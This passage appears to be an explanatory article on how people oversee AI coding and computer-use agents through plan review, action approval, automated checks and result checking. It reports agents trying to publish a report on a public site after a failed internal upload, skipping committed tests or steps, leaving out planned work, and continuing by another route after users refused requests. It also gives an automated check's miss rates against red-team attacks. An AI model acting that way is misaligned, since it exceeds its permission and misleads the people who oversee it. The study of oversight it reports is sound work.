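A person who checked each part of such a plan only as carefully as a command would still reject 39% of plans. To test whether people read plans more carefully than commands, an experimenter would have to plant faults in the plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

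Rejection rates also vary between tools. HULA asks engineers to approve a list of proposed file changes before it writes any code. Felder and colleagues note that in one deployment, engineers approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated. Either HULA's plans were better or its users were less demanding, and the approval rate is not enough to tell which.

### Who makes which decisions

People may also reject more plans because planning is the part of the work they want to control. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and labelled each one as planning or execution, and as made by the user or the agent. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions were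 about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In the Trash example, the developer would typically decide that people need to be able to restore bookmarks, and the agent would decide where to store the deletion date. These shares depend on what the model counted as a decision. If it had counted every line of code, users' share of execution decisions would presumably have been much smaller.

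The agent took more actions per prompt when users left more decisions to it. It took about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions. Prompts from apparent experts in the task led to about 12 actions on average, compared with five for novices. An expert who names the rule a program must follow gives the agent more information than a novice who says that something is broken.

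Part of this gap comes from differences in the work. Each step up a five-point expertise scale went with 9% more actions after Anthropic controlled for the kind of task, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. This compounds to about 41% over four steps, compared with a 140% difference in the raw figures. The model that rated expertise also relied partly on how precisely people phrased their directions, so the rating was not fully independent of how they used the agent.

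Experience with the tool also changes how people supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that experienced users more often approved actions automatically but also more often interrupted the agent. Blockchain News reports that the share of sessions run without any approval requests rose from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among people with around 750 sessions, while interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

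These two changes are consistent, because users who turn off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing a command and have to interrupt it instead. Experienced users therefore seem to watch for trouble rather than give permission in advance. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cautions that new users start with manual approval because it was the default setting. Part of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they never wanted, rather than from growing trust.

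### What a plan can hide

Approval fatigue also occurs in plan review. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, six of whom described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or letting them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the changes or expected to check the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another barely read the code because the plan had already described it.

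That second habit is safe only if the plan is sound and the agent follows it. A plan can look complete even when it depends on a fact the agent doesn't know. One interviewee described a plan that required two systems to connect, which the network did not allow. The only record of this restriction was deep in another team's documentation. The agent had never looked there, and nothing in the plan showed this.

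Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to make such gaps visible. Its plans list what the agent inspected, its assumptions and the evidence for them, the alternatives it rejected, and how to check each phase of the work. Developers can comment on any part and send the plan back for revision. In the experiment, 16 developers each planned two features for the bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

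| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests, checks or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Requests to correct or add behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Developers' commitments that the agent kept | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

After using Waypoint, developers were more willing to let the agent start work, but they did not score significantly better on a quiz about the program and the plan. The quiz had only three questions, so a small gain might not have shown up. Still, people can become more confident about a plan without understanding it measurably better, so their approval does not show how well they understand it.

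The last row of the table shows how often the agents did what the developers had added to the plans. Agents carried out all 32 accepted plans without further help. Most of the broken commitments under ordinary plan mode concerned tests, final checks or working in small increments, which are easy to skip because the program still seems to work without them. In one case, a developer asked for a shared layer of code to avoid changing 83 places individually. The agent created the layer, used it in one place and edited the other places separately. The two sets of commitments differed in content as well as number, so Waypoint's rate may be higher partly because its commitments were easier to keep.

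Better plans also did not produce programs that passed more tests. All 32 programs passed the researchers' tests, and so did 16 that agents wrote without a plan. One of the 32 passed even though the agent had written only the server code and left out the planned changes to the web and mobile versions. Comparing the program with the plan revealed the omission.

Other harmful details arise only after the user has approved the plan. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A review of the plan would not have caught the second attempt, because the agent generated it only after the first one failed. The automated check stopped it. A review of the result would have come too late, since people could have copied the report as soon as it appeared. A developer can usually reverse an edit to a program's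 code, but not the publication of a secret or the loss of a database without a backup.

### Judging a result from the steps behind it

A user who waits for the result still has to check whether it is right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent from Microsoft. In one task, 12 people had the agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

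The agent displayed a record of its steps and screenshots, but participants found it long and repetitive. In a second study, the researchers tried shorter displays and asked 12 people, eight of them from the first study, whether finished answers were correct. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The displays came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

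People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website and compared the right prices without showing that it misread one of them. Reading a summary therefore can't replace checking the steps themselves, but reading every step takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

In the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged 77% of answers correctly with this display and 73% with the original, not a meaningful difference. They identified wrong answers in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed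 to this because some only reflected the agent's mistaken claims.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure, such as an agent exceeding its authority or misreporting what it had done. The failures that participants considered most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice, but the study did not test whether people would detect them. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who had not.

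### Checking partway through

A user can check the work at a few points between the plan and the result. In the user study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred confirming steps at intermediate points chosen by a model to confirming only at the end. The checks saved the most time when the agent made a mistake early. If an agent makes a mistake at step 4 of a 20-step task, it may build another 16 steps on the mistake before a check at the end, but only one if the user checks every five steps. For a mistake at step 19, the earlier checks would be wasted effort.

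Users can also create these checkpoints by handing over one part of a task at a time. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers use a coding agent on 33 real problems in programs they knew. Developers who divided a problem into parts succeeded more often than those who gave the agent the whole problem, but averaged 11.0 prompts per problem instead of 7.0. The developers chose their own approach, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The agents of early 2025 were also much weaker than those of late 2026, which can often complete on their own the kind of task that developers then had to divide.

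### Designs that combine the levels

Magentic-UI lets people edit the plan, take over the browser while the agent works, approve irreversible actions and review the final answer. A user buying museum tickets can tell the agent beforehand to use the museum's own website, then approve the payment separately. This puts action-level approval where a mistake would be hardest to undo. But the same system produced the wrong aquarium answers. The estimated ticket price was neither part of the plan nor an irreversible action, so neither plan editing nor action approval applied to it.

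Claude Code's newer default leaves most single actions to the automated check, which screens for destructive or irreversible actions and those aimed outside the user's own working environment. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Users can still review plans and results, but in this mode they cannot approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address.

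This division of labour takes away the task that Anthropic's testers did worst, but the check makes mistakes too. In tests, it missed 12% of the attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research at first, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the figures do not show how often the check fails in ordinary use. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

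The system by Zhou and colleagues divides up the plan instead of the actions. It turns a request for a website into a tree of topics, such as main functions and design, and asks the user a few closed questions about each. The user chooses or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know", and the system revises the remaining topics accordingly. Each judgement is small, but it concerns what the user wants, not how the agent should write the code. In Metz and colleagues' terms, the questions are narrow in content but can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

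With GPT-5, the resulting specifications met 67% of simulated users' requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference was smaller, at 62% compared with 57%. The researchers also tried the system with one real non-expert on ten cases, and the specifications improved as the person answered more questions. They warn that the system can amplify an early misunderstanding because it uses each answer to shape later questions.

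A combined design also has to settle whether a refusal applies to one step or to the whole approach. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route respected the earlier refusals. Someone who stops an agent from reading a file of passwords may object only to opening that file, or to any approach that needs a password, and the agent has to guess which from a single "no". Salerno and colleagues propose that permission requests let people choose between these two meanings and show whether the user could reverse the action afterwards.
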